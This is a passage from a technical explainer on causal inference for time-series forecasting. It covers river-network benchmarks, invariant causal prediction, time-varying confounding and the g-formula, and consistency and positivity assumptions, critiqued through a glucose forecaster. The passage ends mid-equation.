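Real rivers can test these methods because the direction of flow gives the correct answer, a link from each station to the next one downstream. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) provides river flows recorded every 15 minutes from 2019 to 2023 at 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. The data violate several of the assumptions above. Rain affects many stations at once, and the delay between stations shortens when the water is high.

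The benchmark samples small networks from the map and scores each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true link receives a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Time Series Causal Discovery via Context-Conditioned and Causality-Augmented Pretraining* (Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods on ten sets of networks from eastern Germany. In two of the sets, the benchmark's designers removed a station that fed several others, which creates a hidden common cause. The table shows five of the methods.

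| Method | Type | Average of ten sets | Hidden cause, 3 stations | Hidden cause, 5 stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCDF | attention-based | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| CUTS+ | neural Granger | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| PCMCI | independence tests | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Linear regression on past values | classic Granger | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| PTCD | pretrained network | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The attention-based and neural Granger methods performed close to chance, and the old linear method beat both. Ouyang and colleagues trained their new method, PTCD, on simulated series before adapting it to the Bavarian rivers. The simulated data included interventions and known causal graphs, which ordinary forecasting models never get in training.

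Stein and colleagues also tested a baseline that ignores timing and assumes the river with the larger average flow is downstream. It averages 0.73 over the same ten sets, higher than PCMCI. They reported each method at its best settings, which they chose knowing the correct answers, and acknowledge that this may overstate performance. *AutoCause* (2026) tested the causal methods on 30 networks of five stations and found F1 scores between 0.57 and 0.60. F1 combines the share of reported links that are true with the share of true links found. The uncertainty intervals overlapped, so no method was clearly best. *SC3D* (2026) reports that TCDF and a neural Granger method performed much worse on networks of 20 stations than on networks of 10.

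A method can have a fairly high AUROC even when most of the links it reports are false. Fesanghary and Havaldar applied an independence-testing method to 12 stations on the main branch of the Elbe, which have 11 true links. The method found all 11 but also reported 106 false ones, with an AUROC of 0.84. They then trained a forecaster to prune the links and ran it on 50 randomly chosen one-month windows, keeping only links that appeared in more than 70% of them. This left nine true links and one false one. They explain that a rainstorm connects stations only in the months it affects, while the river flows all year. A confounder that operated every month could produce false links that pass the same filter.

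Neural methods look better on simulated data. Yi and colleagues ran more than 110,000 experiments on simulated series that violated the methods' assumptions in eight ways, including hidden confounders, and found that deep learning methods did best in most scenarios. They tested CUTS+ too, but its poor result on the rivers suggests that robustness in simulations does not reliably carry over to real systems, which violate several assumptions at once.

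### Invariant causal prediction

Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed a form of variable selection in 2016 that does aim at causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, needs data from several environments, such as different seasons, shops or years. The idea is that the relation between a target and its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change, while a relation due to confounding often shifts. The procedure has three steps:

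1. For every possible set of candidate variables, including the empty set, model the target from that set.
2. Test whether the relation, including the spread of the errors, is the same in every environment, and reject the set if it is not.
3. Return only the variables that belong to every set that passed.

Suppose the long river is the target, and the candidates are yesterday's level of the short river (X) and the rainfall two days ago (Z). In one season, a reservoir on the short river releases water irregularly, which raises the variance of u from 1 to 3. In another, more variable rainfall raises the variance of Z to 4.

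| Season | Slope on X alone | Error variance | Slope on Z alone | Error variance | Variance of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reservoir releases | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Variable rain | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

With data from all three seasons, X alone fails because its slope changes, and the empty set fails because the variance of the long river changes. Z alone passes, and so does Z together with X, where the coefficient on X is zero. Z is the only variable in both passing sets, so the method returns Z, which is rainfall, the true cause.

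The method guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that every variable it returns is a direct cause of the target. The guarantee requires that no environment changes the target's own mechanism, no hidden common cause connects the target to the candidates, and the model has the right form. The set of true causes then passes its test 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, any variable common to all passing sets must be a true cause. The method may still miss some causes.

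In practice, the method often leaves out most or all of the causes. If the records cover only the ordinary and the reservoir seasons, the long river behaves the same in both, so the empty set passes and the method returns nothing, although rainfall still drives the river. Similar environments and short records also make it hard to reject wrong sets. Because the method returns only variables that belong to every passing set, each extra set that passes can remove variables from the answer but never add any. Two candidates that closely track each other may each pass alone, and then the method returns neither. If the model is wrong or an environment affects the target directly, every set may fail.

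Hidden causes add a further difficulty. Without a rainfall record, the method rejects both X and the empty set when it compares the ordinary season with the season of variable rain, so it correctly returns no cause. But if a hidden confounder's influence stays steady, the predictive link it creates can also look stable. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) addresses this ambiguity. Its experiments use natural changes of regime, including some in the river data, as stand-ins for interventions, without knowing which variables each change affected. A retailer who treated each branch or year as an environment would also not know which variables differed because of the change in environment, and would have to argue that none of the differences altered how customers respond to price.

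## Sequential ignorability and treatments that respond to the past

When a doctor reviews a prescription at every visit or a shop manager sets a price every week, each decision can depend on what followed the last one. This makes it hard to estimate the effect of a plan that covers several decisions, such as treating a patient in both of the next two months, because the analyst has to separate the effects of the treatments from the reasons people chose them. Sequential ignorability, one of the three assumptions that Schultz and colleagues declined to make for Zalando's prices, allows this separation.

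### The assumption in symbols

Let A_0, A_1, …, A_K be the treatments at successive steps, and Y the final outcome. L_k stands for everything that enters the record between the treatments A_{k−1} and A_k, such as test results and intermediate outcomes. A plan a = (a_0, …, a_K) sets the treatment at every step, and Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have under that plan. Sequential ignorability requires that, at every step k,

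Y(a) ⊥ A_k | A_0 = a_0, …, A_{k−1} = a_{k−1}, L_0, …, L_k

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a doctor now treats some patients and not others, among a group with identical records who have all followed the plan so far. The assumption holds if both subgroups would have the same distribution of outcomes under the plan. Miguel Hernán and James Robins call this condition sequential exchangeability in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024).

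An investigator can make sequential ignorability true by design. In a sequentially randomised trial, a lottery decides each treatment, with probabilities that may depend only on the patient's record. Hernán and Robins imagine a trial in HIV patients that treats previously untreated people with probability 0.4 if their latest blood test is good and 0.8 if it is poor, and previously treated people with probability 0.5. Unrecorded facts about the patients can still affect their test results and later health, but they can affect treatment only through the record. Because the probabilities are never 0 or 1, positivity also holds.

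Treatment is not randomized in ordinary hospital records, so sequential ignorability is an assumption that nothing outside the record influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' health. Specialists can say which variables doctors usually consult, and an analyst can collect those. But Hernán and Robins write that the question of whether the collected variables are enough "can never be answered with certainty".

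The record has to include past treatments as well as test results. If investigators lack medical files and use a questionnaire instead, some patients will misreport which treatments they took. The analysis may then find an effect of the latest treatment even if no treatment had any effect.

### A drug that changes the symptom it treats

Suppose a doctor checks each HIV patient's CD4 count every month. This is the concentration of a type of immune cell in the blood, and a low count is a bad sign. The doctor prescribes a drug more often when the count is low, and the drug raises the count. The count is therefore a reason for the next prescription and also a result of the last one. Unrecorded damage to the immune system, U, lowers the count and worsens later health. Over two months, the arrows are

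A_0 → L_1 → A_1

L_1 ← U → Y

Suppose also that the drug has no effect on later health, so that a correct analysis should find none.

If the analyst doesn't adjust for the count, the path A_1 ← L_1 ← U → Y stays open. Patients who received the drug in the second month tended to have low counts and were already sicker, so the drug appears harmful.

If the analyst compares only patients with equal counts, that path closes but another opens, because the count is a collider on A_0 → L_1 ← U → Y. When two patients both have a low count and only one took the drug in the first month, the one who took it probably has worse immune damage, since the count is low despite the drug. The first month's treatment therefore appears harmful. The same collider bias gave the large breakfast a negative score in Martin and Haufe's diabetes example.

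In many real cases the symptom also affects the outcome directly, which makes it a mediator too. Comparing patients with equal symptoms then also blocks part of the first treatment's effect, according to the University of Oxford lecture notes *Time-varying confounding*.

This combination is called time-varying confounding. Hernán and Robins use the narrower term "treatment-confounder feedback", because a confounder can also change over time without responding to treatment. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of clinical prediction models, calls it the central methodological challenge in estimating treatment effects over time.

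### A trial with 32,000 patients

Hernán and Robins illustrate the problem with a hypothetical trial of 32,000 patients. A coin toss decides treatment in the first month. In the second month, patients with a high CD4 count receive the drug with probability 0.4 and those with a low count with probability 0.8. The outcome is a health score, with higher values indicating better health.

| First month | CD4 count | Second month | Patients | Mean health score |
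|---|---|---|---|---|
| untreated | high | untreated | 2,400 | 84 |
| untreated | high | treated | 1,600 | 84 |
| untreated | low | untreated | 2,400 | 52 |
| untreated | low | treated | 9,600 | 52 |
| treated | high | untreated | 4,800 | 76 |
| treated | high | treated | 3,200 | 76 |
| treated | low | untreated | 1,600 | 44 |
| treated | low | treated | 6,400 | 44 |

The second month's drug has no effect, since the scores are the same with and without it in every pair of rows. A coin toss decided who got the first month's drug, and the average score is 60 in both halves of the trial, so that drug has no effect either. Always treating and never treating should therefore lead to the same result.

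Comparing the patients who followed each plan gives a different answer. The 9,600 patients treated in both months average 54.7, and the 4,800 treated in neither average 68, so treatment seems to lower the average by 13.3 points. Comparing the same patients within CD4 groups gives 76 − 84 = −8 for high counts and 44 − 52 = −8 for low counts. Any weighted average of these two differences is also −8, but the correct answer is zero.

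The table fits a simple mechanism with three kinds of patient whom the investigators cannot tell apart:

| Immune damage | Share of patients | Count without the drug | Count with the drug | Health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild | 25% | high | high | 84 |
| moderate | 25% | low | high | 68 |
| severe | 50% | low | low | 44 |

The drug's only effect is to raise the count of the moderate patients. Among patients with high counts, the untreated are all mild cases and average 84, while the treated are half mild and half moderate and average 76. Among patients with low counts, the untreated include some moderate cases and average 52, while the treated are all severe cases and average 44. The treated patients do worse at both count levels because they are sicker on average than the untreated patients with the same count.

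### Deriving the g-formula

Robins published a solution, the g-formula, in 1986. With two treatments and one set of records between them, we can express the potential outcome in terms of quantities in the table in four steps.

1. E[Y(a_0, a_1)] = E[Y(a_0, a_1) | A_0 = a_0]. This uses sequential ignorability at the first step: the patients who received a_0 are representative of everyone. Positivity ensures that there are such patients.
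2. This equals Σ_l E[Y(a_0, a_1) | A_0 = a_0, L_1 = l] P(L_1 = l | A_0 = a_0). The step splits an average into groups and needs no causal assumption.
3. This equals Σ_l E[Y(a_0, a_1) | A_0 = a_0, L_1 = l, A_1 = a_1] P(L_1 = l | A_0 = a_0). Sequential ignorability at the second step allows it, and positivity ensures that every group contains patients who received a_1.
4. This equals Σ_l E[Y | A_0 = a_0, L_1 = l, A_1 = a_1] P(L_1 = l | A_0 = a_0). By consistency, patients who in fact received a_0 and a_1 show the outcome Y(a_0, a_1).

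For the trial, the formula gives

never treating: 84 × 0.25 + 52 × 0.75 = 60

always treating: 76 × 0.50 + 44 × 0.50 = 60

The formula uses the same group averages as the faulty comparisons but weights them differently. The weights 0.25 and 0.75 are the shares of high and low counts among all 16,000 patients who were untreated in the first month, regardless of whether they were treated in the second.

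With more steps, the formula multiplies one such probability for each set of records:

E[Y(a)] = Σ_l E[Y | a, l] Π_k P(l_k | a_0, …, a_{k−1}, l_0, …, l_{k−1})

Each factor depends only on treatments that came before l_k.

In practice, analysts have too many histories to tabulate, so they fit models and simulate. For two treatments, *Treatment Effect Learning Under Sequential Randomization* (2025) fits one model for the intermediate variable and one for the outcome. It then draws many values of the intermediate variable under the chosen first treatment and averages the predicted outcomes. *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026) presents the same procedure as a forecast. Starting from the patient's history, the analyst sets the next treatment, draws the next state from a one-step model, adds both to the history, and repeats until the forecast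 horizon.

The calculation can also run backwards. *OrthoGen* (Garriga, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2026) starts at the last treatment, where the final outcome is on record, and models the outcome's distribution given the history and the planned treatment. It then averages that distribution over the records that could follow the previous treatment, and repeats this step back to the time of the forecast. Under the three assumptions, the result is the distribution of the potential outcome for a patient with the history recorded by then. This avoids simulating every test result between the forecast and the outcome.

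### Forecasts that take the whole plan at once

Many forecasting models, including the Temporal Fusion Transformer, take known-future inputs for the entire forecast period in a single pass. If the treatment plan is among those inputs, the model learns

E[Y | H, A_0 = a_0, …, A_K = a_K]

where H is the recorded history at the start. This is the average among patients who turned out to follow the plan. Garriga and colleagues state that its distributional version generally differs from the distribution under an intervention, even if the assumptions hold at every step. A one-pass model trained on the 32,000 patients would therefore forecast 54.7 for always treating and 68 for never treating, and a user would read the difference as harm.

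Both numbers are correct as predictions. Half of the patients treated in the first month have a low CD4 count, but the share is two thirds among those treated in both months. If a colleague reports that a patient will receive the drug in both months, the second prescription is therefore evidence that the count will fall. If a doctor instead decides today to treat in both months regardless of the count, the second prescription provides no such evidence, and the correct share is half.

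If the model also takes the second month's CD4 count as an input, the user has to supply a value for it. Entering the same value for both plans gives the within-group answer, −8.

The error can reverse the sign of an estimated price effect. Suppose a shop's demand for crackers is high in half of all fortnights and low in the other half. The shop always charges full price in the first week, and that week's sales show whether demand is high or low. In the second week it sells 120 packets at full price if demand is high and 60 if it is low, and a discount adds 20 packets in either case. The manager discounts after 90% of low-demand first weeks and 10% of high-demand ones.

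| Second week | Average in the records | Result if the manager sets it regardless |
|---|---|---|
| full price | 114 | 90 |
| discount | 86 | 110 |

A one-pass forecast made before the first week shows a discount reducing sales by 28 packets, when it would increase them by 20. The manager in this example reacts only to first-week sales, which are in the records. But those sales have not happened yet when the model makes the forecast, so the model cannot adjust for them. A forecast made at the start of the second week, with first-week sales as an input, would show the gain correctly.

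Governments also respond to the outcomes they want to change. Zhang and Crawford (2025), in *Time-varying confounding in epidemic intervention evaluations*, study policies that depend on case counts. If governments tend to lift restrictions when infections are falling, the places that lifted them will mostly be ones where the epidemic was already receding. Averaging over those places makes lifting look safer than it would be elsewhere. Zhang and Crawford call such plans opportunistic, meaning that the intermediate outcomes that make the rest of the plan more likely also lead to a better final outcome.

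### When the two answers agree

The one-pass forecast and the g-formula give the same number if the probability of each treatment depends only on the starting history H and earlier treatments, not on the later values L_1, …, L_K.

To prove this, write both as weighted averages of the same quantity, E[Y | H, a, l]. The one-pass weights are products of P(l_k | H, l_1, …, l_{k−1}, a_0, …, a_K), which involves the whole plan. The g-formula's weights are products of P(l_k | H, l_1, …, l_{k−1}, a_0, …, a_{k−1}), which involves only earlier treatments. By Bayes' theorem, the first probability is the second multiplied by a ratio, which Zhang and Crawford derive for epidemics:

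s_k = P(a_k, …, a_K | H, a_0, …, a_{k−1}, l_1, …, l_k) / P(a_k, …, a_K | H, a_0, …, a_{k−1}, l_1, …, l_{k−1})

The numerator is the chance that the rest of the plan will happen, given records through l_k. The denominator is the same chance given only the records before l_k. We still need to show that s_k = 1.

1. Expand the numerator by the chain rule. It is a sum over the future records l_{k+1}, …, l_K, and each term multiplies the probabilities of the remaining treatments by the probabilities of those records.
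2. By assumption, the treatment probabilities depend only on H and earlier treatments. They are the same in every term, so they come out of the sum.
3. What remains in the sum is the total probability of all possible future records, which is 1. The numerator is therefore the product of P(a_j | H, a_0, …, a_{j−1}) for j from k to K.
4. This product does not contain l_k. The denominator is the average of the numerator over the possible values of l_k, so it equals the numerator, and s_k = 1.

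This holds at every step, so the two sets of weights are equal and the averages agree.

In the trial, the ratios differ from 1. Of the patients treated in the first month, 60% receive the drug again, but 80% of those with a low count do, so the ratio for low counts is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33. Multiplying the correct share of low counts, one half, by 1.33 gives the two thirds that the one-pass forecast uses.

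The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The answers also agree if the intermediate records would not help predict the outcome once the history and the whole plan are known. This is always the case when the plan has only one treatment, because there are then no intermediate records. So a shop that sets its promotion calendar for the quarter in advance and keeps to it avoids this particular error, as does a forecast that changes only the next price.

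The number can agree with the g-formula and still not be causal. If the manager scheduled promotions for weeks with a festival, and the festival is missing from H, then sequential ignorability fails at the start and both calculations give the same wrong answer. Hernán and Robins call confounding "solely time-fixed" when adjusting for the variables recorded at the start is enough to make a valid comparison between people who followed different plans.

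### Weighting and marginal structural models

Another method, inverse-probability weighting, models how doctors choose treatments instead of how symptoms develop. It weights each patient by 1 divided by the probability of the treatments that patient received, given the record at each step. Patients who received an unlikely series of treatments count for more, because they stand in for similar patients who were treated differently.

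In the trial, a patient with a low count who was untreated in both months had probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and has a weight of 10. One with a high count had probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and has a weight of 3.33. There are 2,400 patients of each sort, so they count as 24,000 and 8,000, and their weighted average score is

(52 × 24,000 + 84 × 8,000) / 32,000 = 60

The same calculation for patients treated in both months also gives 60. In the weighted population, the CD4 count no longer affects who receives the drug, so comparing people who followed different plans is valid.

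With 100 months and a yes-or-no treatment, there are 2^100 possible plans, far more than any study has patients. A marginal structural model fills the gaps by assuming how the average potential outcome depends on the plan. The simplest example in *Causal Inference* uses the number of treated months:

E[Y(a)] = β_0 + β_1 (a_0 + … + a_K)

The analyst estimates β_1 with an ordinary regression of the outcome on months of treatment, using the weights. If only the last five months of treatment affect the outcome, the model is misspecified and its estimates will be wrong.

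The weights also become unstable over long plans, because each is the inverse of a product of many probabilities. A patient who had a low count and a 0.2 probability of no treatment each month, and went untreated for ten months, would have a weight of almost ten million. A few such patients could determine the whole result. Ma, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2025), in *DeepBlip*, cite this instability as a reason to prefer structural nested models, which estimate how much each single treatment adds to the outcome and combine these increments. Another common remedy is to use stabilised weights, which replace the 1 in the numerator with the probability of the treatments received, conditional on earlier treatments alone.

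Hernán and Robins describe a paradox in the g-formula. If treatment changes the symptom but has no effect on the outcome, the standard models for the outcome and the symptom generally cannot both be correct, and the estimate that combines them may show a false effect. They expect this bias to be small compared with random variation in most studies. Doubly robust methods, including that of Garriga and colleagues, combine a model of the outcome with a model of treatment and give a valid answer in large samples if either model is correct.

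### Unrecorded reasons for treatment

All of these methods assume sequential ignorability, so none of them corrects for a reason for treatment that was not recorded. If the hospital in the trial had lost the CD4 counts, the g-formula would have nothing to average over and would reduce to the plain averages, 54.7 and 68. Weighting would give every patient on the same plan the same weight and produce the same two numbers.

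Agreement between the two methods is therefore no evidence against hidden confounders. When both are computed directly from a table, without fitted models, they give identical results whether or not the assumptions hold. If versions that use fitted models disagree by more than chance would explain, at least one model is wrong. Even when they agree, the doctor may have treated patients because they looked frail, which the record may not mention.

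Some unrecorded reasons for treatment still allow certain effects to be estimated. Hernán and Robins consider a clinic visit that is missing from the database, makes the first prescription more likely and also affects the CD4 measurement. If the measured count has no effect of its own on later health, the records are still enough to estimate the result of a fixed plan such as always treating. They are not enough for a plan such as "treat only if the count is low", because that plan uses the count to decide who is treated, and the missing visit confounds the drug's effect on the count.

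Simulating one step at a time does not avoid the difficulty. Zhang and Crawford observe that the epidemic models used to simulate lockdowns can be special cases of the g-formula, but that researchers rarely discuss whether the variables in those models include everything that governments responded to. The same problem arises for a model that simulates cracker sales week by week. If the manager cuts prices only in response to recorded sales, the simulation can reproduce the g-formula. But if the manager also cuts prices on hearing that a competitor is about to open nearby, the simulated effect of a price cut will include the customers lost to the competitor.

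## Consistency and positivity, tested on a glucose forecaster

Sequential ignorability concerns why people received a treatment. Consistency requires the treatment to mean the same thing in the records as in the plan, and positivity requires the records to contain enough of it. Isaac and colleagues rely on all three assumptions for SSM-CGM, the glucose forecaster whose hidden attention they read. They defend each one explicitly, which makes their model a good test case.

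### One treatment or several

Consistency, as before, means that if a person's actual treatment A was a, their observed outcome Y equals Y(a). The textbook *Causal Inference* splits the assumption into two parts, defining the counterfactual outcome and linking it to the observed data. The equation Y = Y(a) is the link, and it makes sense only if Y(a) is a single value. NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* quotes a definition by Hernán and Robins that requires treatment values to correspond to "well-defined interventions" that match the versions of treatment in the data. In its example, a study of paracetamol for chronic pain, some participants take one dose a week and others one a day, so "taking paracetamol" refers to two treatments.

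Heart rate has the same problem. A watch can record the same 107 beats a minute whether someone went running, drank strong coffee or caught a fever. But working muscles draw glucose from the blood, whereas an infection tends to raise blood glucose. Suppose, for illustration, that the three causes change glucose by the amounts below, in milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), and that the mix of causes differs between two groups of people.

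| Why heart rate rose | Change in glucose | Share in group 1 | Share in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| running | −15 | 60% | 20% |
| caffeine | +5 | 30% | 70% |
| fever | +25 | 10% | 10% |
| average change | | −5 | +3 |

With unlimited data and no other difference between people, an analyst would find that a heart rate of 107 lowers glucose in the first group and raises it in the second. Both numbers are correct averages. Neither tells someone in the first group what a cup of coffee would do. If K is the version of the treatment, the records give

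Σ_k P(K = k | A = a) E[Y(a, k)]

so the estimate depends on how common each version happened to be.

According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, consistency allows versions of a treatment to differ as long as the differences do not meaningfully change the effect. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* applies the same idea to hospital care, where the equipment, clinician or workflow should not affect the outcome once a patient is due to receive a treatment.

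Physical activity is hard to fit into this scheme even in a randomised trial. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* discusses EXACT, a trial that compared rehabilitation with advice alone and classified patients' activity as low or high from a weekly total. The analysis has to assume that every way of reaching a given level has the same effect on leg function, which the article describes as at best approximately true.

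A treatment can also have a different effect when people choose it than when an intervention leads them to take it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of breastfeeding, which mothers may continue for months or stop early. Mothers persuaded to start by an intervention might continue for a different length of time than mothers who chose to start, and their infants' weights at three months could differ too.

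Writing Y(a) for one unit also assumes that other units' treatments do not affect that unit's outcome. *Causal assumptions* gives vaccines as a case where this fails. It also fails in retail when a discount at one branch draws customers away from another.

### Hour of day, store number and body weight

Some of the highest-ranked inputs in forecasting models do not correspond to any treatment. Hour of day dominated the future inputs in Lim and colleagues' electricity model, but nobody can set it. A government can move the clocks, an employer can move a shift and a utility can make power cheaper at night, but each of these would change consumption in its own way. Comparing recorded consumption at noon and at six in the evening does not show the effect of any of them.

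Renumbering a shop, by contrast, is a well-defined intervention, but like renumbering an item, it should not change sales. Entering another shop's number in the model produces a forecast for something like that other shop. Moving the shop or doubling its floor area would be a real treatment, but the shop number does not separate location and size from everything else about the shop.

Body weight is a harder case. It can change and plausibly affects health, but dieting, exercise, surgery and serious illness can all bring someone to the same weight, with different consequences for how long they live. Epidemiologists have argued for years about whether weight can have an effect of its own.

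### Assumption or theorem

Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argued that observational studies of obesity and mortality violate consistency because they do not specify how they would change people's body mass index. Different methods could lead to different mortality even if the same person ended up with the same index. On this view, the effect of obesity on mortality is not yet well defined. Stephen Cole and Constantine Frangakis also treated consistency as an assumption that rules out side effects of the treatment on the outcome.

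Pearl disagrees. In *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, he argues that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals and holds even when versions of a treatment have side effects. The proof is short. In a structural causal model, a function determines each variable from its direct causes and from background factors U:

Y = f(X, U)

The potential outcome Y(x) is defined as f(x, U), the result of replacing X with x. For a person whose X equals x, Y = f(X, U) = f(x, U) = Y(x).

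In *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* (2018), Pearl applies this to Hernán and Taubman's example. Here do(obesity = x) refers to a hypothetical minimal intervention that sets obesity to x and changes nothing else, so its effect does not depend on diet or exercise. Pearl compares obesity to tyre pressure. Nobody can change a gas's pressure without also changing its volume, temperature or amount, yet people sensibly discuss how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Pearl argues that, by Hernán and Taubman's criterion, even blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ.

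Pearl also gives a practical reason to want such effects. Suppose a salesman offers a drug that reduces obesity, and the buyer knows that obesity has no effect on anything they care about. The buyer can refuse the drug without studying any other way of losing weight.

Other critics object to the consequences for epidemiology. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that if states such as obesity, high blood pressure or carrying the BRCA1 gene cannot be causes, epidemiologists can study only interventions. Defenders reply that an intervention has to be well defined but need not be humanly feasible. In *Authors' Reply to*, a response to a letter by VanderWeele and others, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) answer that the notion of an intervention is itself unclear. *Inconsistent consistency* (Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the well-defined intervention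 assumption in applied research.

Pearl's proof is valid, but the practical difficulty remains because the proof assumes that the outcome responds to X through the function f. Suppose glucose responds to running, caffeine and fever but not to the heartbeat itself. Then these are common causes of heart rate and glucose in the structural model, and the effect of do(heart rate = 107) on glucose is zero. A doctor could approximate this intervention by raising the rate of a patient's pacemaker. Pearl would therefore attribute the −5 in the first group to confounding, while Hernán would ask which way of raising heart rate the analyst had in mind. They disagree about whether there is an effect to estimate, but on both accounts the −5 does not predict what happens when a person's heart rate goes up.

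### Naming a realistic shift

*Estimating the causal effects of income on health* (2024) says that arguably no exposure satisfies consistency in the strictest sense, since some variation always remains. It recommends that researchers state which kinds of exposure an estimate combines and how they are likely to differ.

Researchers can also change the question. *Nonparametric Causal Effects Based on Longitudinal Modified Treatment Policies* (2024) describes interventions in which the new treatment is a function of the treatment a person would have received anyway. A forecaster's user might ask what would happen if each person walked 15 minutes more after lunch than they otherwise would:

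d(a) = a + 15

This names an action that people can take. It also requires less of the data, because someone who would not have walked at all needs to resemble people who walked for 15 minutes, not an hour. But the analysis no longer estimates what would happen if everyone walked for exactly an hour. The shift also has to apply to an action. "Ten more beats a minute than usual" is as vague as "107 beats a minute", because either could result from running or coffee.

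### Positivity over a whole plan

For a plan a = (a_0, …, a_K), positivity requires that at every step k

P(A_k = a_k | A_0 = a_0, …, A_{k−1} = a_{k−1}, L_0, …, L_k) > 0

for every history that can occur under the plan. If doctors always treat patients whose count falls below some level, the records contain nobody with a low count who went untreated, and any estimate for such patients is an extrapolation.

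*Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* (2026) notes that positivity is the only one of the three assumptions that researchers can check directly in data, and that it fails for interventions that move everyone to attendance. Positivity requires that, among people with similar histories, some attend and some do not, because otherwise there is nobody to compare. Continuous or repeated treatments make violations more likely, according to *Nonparametric Causal Effects Based on Longitudinal Modified Treatment Policies*.

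The number of examples in the data falls quickly as a run of high heart-rate readings gets longer. Suppose a watch reports a high heart rate in 5% of its five-minute readings, and a high reading is followed by another with probability 0.8. The probability that k readings in a row are all high is then 0.05 × 0.8^(k−1). The table applies this to a data set with two million starting points. Its last column counts only runs that follow one particular recent history, such as high but falling glucose two hours after a meal, assuming that this history occurs at one starting point in a thousand.

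| Length of plan | Readings | Probability | Examples | Examples with that history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 | 5% | 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 1.6% | 33,000 | 33 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 0.43% | 8,600 | 9 |
| 3 hours | 36 | 0.002% | 41 | 0.04 |

The probability never reaches zero, so positivity formally holds throughout. But the one-hour estimate for this history depends on nine examples, and because the windows overlap, all nine could come from one or two walks. The three-hour plan probably has no examples. A neural network still returns a forecast for that plan, since it returns an output for any input.

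### What SSM-CGM forecasts and reports

SSM-CGM, a model Isaac and colleagues published in October 2025, forecasts glucose over the next hour in five-minute steps. They trained it on data from 741 people in AI-READI, a diabetes study of adults over 40. Of these people, 303 had type 2 diabetes, 163 had prediabetes and 275 had normal glucose. They each wore a glucose sensor and a smartwatch for eight to ten days, which produced more than two million measurements in total.

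The network has Mamba layers in place of the Temporal Fusion Transformer's recurrent and attention layers. The table gives the mean absolute error of both models in mg/dL.

| History supplied | SSM-CGM | Temporal Fusion Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 5.97 | 6.07 |
| 24 hours | 5.66 | 6.06 |
| 48 hours | 5.40 | 5.77 |

The 95% intervals of the two models overlap in every row. For the loss that the models minimise in training, the intervals do not overlap at 24 and 48 hours, so SSM-CGM is probably somewhat more accurate.

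These errors are lower than a user could expect, because both models received inputs that nobody has in advance. Besides the time of day, they received the watch's signals for the forecast hour, such as heart rate, respiration rate and steps, and flags marking probable meals. Isaac and colleagues describe these as proxies for planned activities, but the signals used in the test were those the watch actually recorded during that hour.

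Participant ID, which plays the same role as a store number, had the largest selection weight among the fixed attributes, 0.47, followed by the variability of the person's glucose at 0.26 and diabetes status at 0.09. The researchers held out only the last two hours of each person's data for validation and testing, so the model had already seen days of records from everyone it was tested on. Encoder length, the amount of history supplied to the model, had a weight of 0.07, more than age at 0.04, although it describes the record, not the person. Meal flags, stress, heart rate and respiration rate were prominent among the inputs that vary over time.

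For the what-if forecasts, Isaac and colleagues set one future signal to two standard deviations above the person's own average for an hour, only at times of day when such values were common. On average, the largest change in forecast glucose within the hour was −5.0 mg/dL for heart rate and +1.2 mg/dL for respiration rate. They write these forecasts as distributions under do(X = a), and that causal reading depends on the three assumptions.

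They also found that the heart rate responses correlated with cardiovascular and blood sugar markers, and the respiration responses with body fat and inflammation. These patterns are medically plausible but weak evidence for causation, because a confounded association could also differ between healthier and less healthy people.

### A common scale for heart rate

Isaac and colleagues' first of two arguments for consistency is that objective sensors ensure that observed and planned values are on the same scale. A heart rate of 107 is then the same number of beats in the plan and in the records, but a shared scale does not make a run, a coffee and a fever the same treatment, as consistency requires.

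The second argument for consistency is that the what-if forecast equals the ordinary forecast when the planned sequence matches the observed one. That is true of any model that gives the same output for the same input, including the stadium shop's forecaster, whose price effect had the wrong sign. Consistency is a claim about people's glucose, so no property of the network can establish it.

The what-ifs change one signal at a time, which makes it harder to say which treatment they represent. Steps and calories burned presumably stay at their recorded values, and a heart rate of 107 without extra steps looks more like stress, caffeine or fever than a run. Yet the researchers interpret the daytime increases as consistent with physical activity. They mention using scheduled exercise, meals or sleep among possible extensions, because people can plan activities but not their heart rate minute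 by minute.

### Common causes of heart rate and glucose

Isaac and colleagues defend the assumption of sequential ignorability by arguing that intervening directly on heart rate, rather than on unobserved upstream causes such as fitness or hormones, leaves less room for hidden confounding. They add that the detailed history of glucose, activity, meals and heart rate makes the assumption more credible.

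The history helps because it can stand in for some of the missing causes, but choosing to intervene on heart rate does not remove confounding from the data. Adrenaline raises the heart rate and also makes the liver release glucose. An intervention on heart rate would stop hormones from affecting it, but the model was trained on records in which they did.

The stadium shop's structure, applied to heart rate, shows how large the error can be. Measure heart rate H in standard deviations from a person's average, and suppose that exercise E accounts for half of its variance:

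H = E + N

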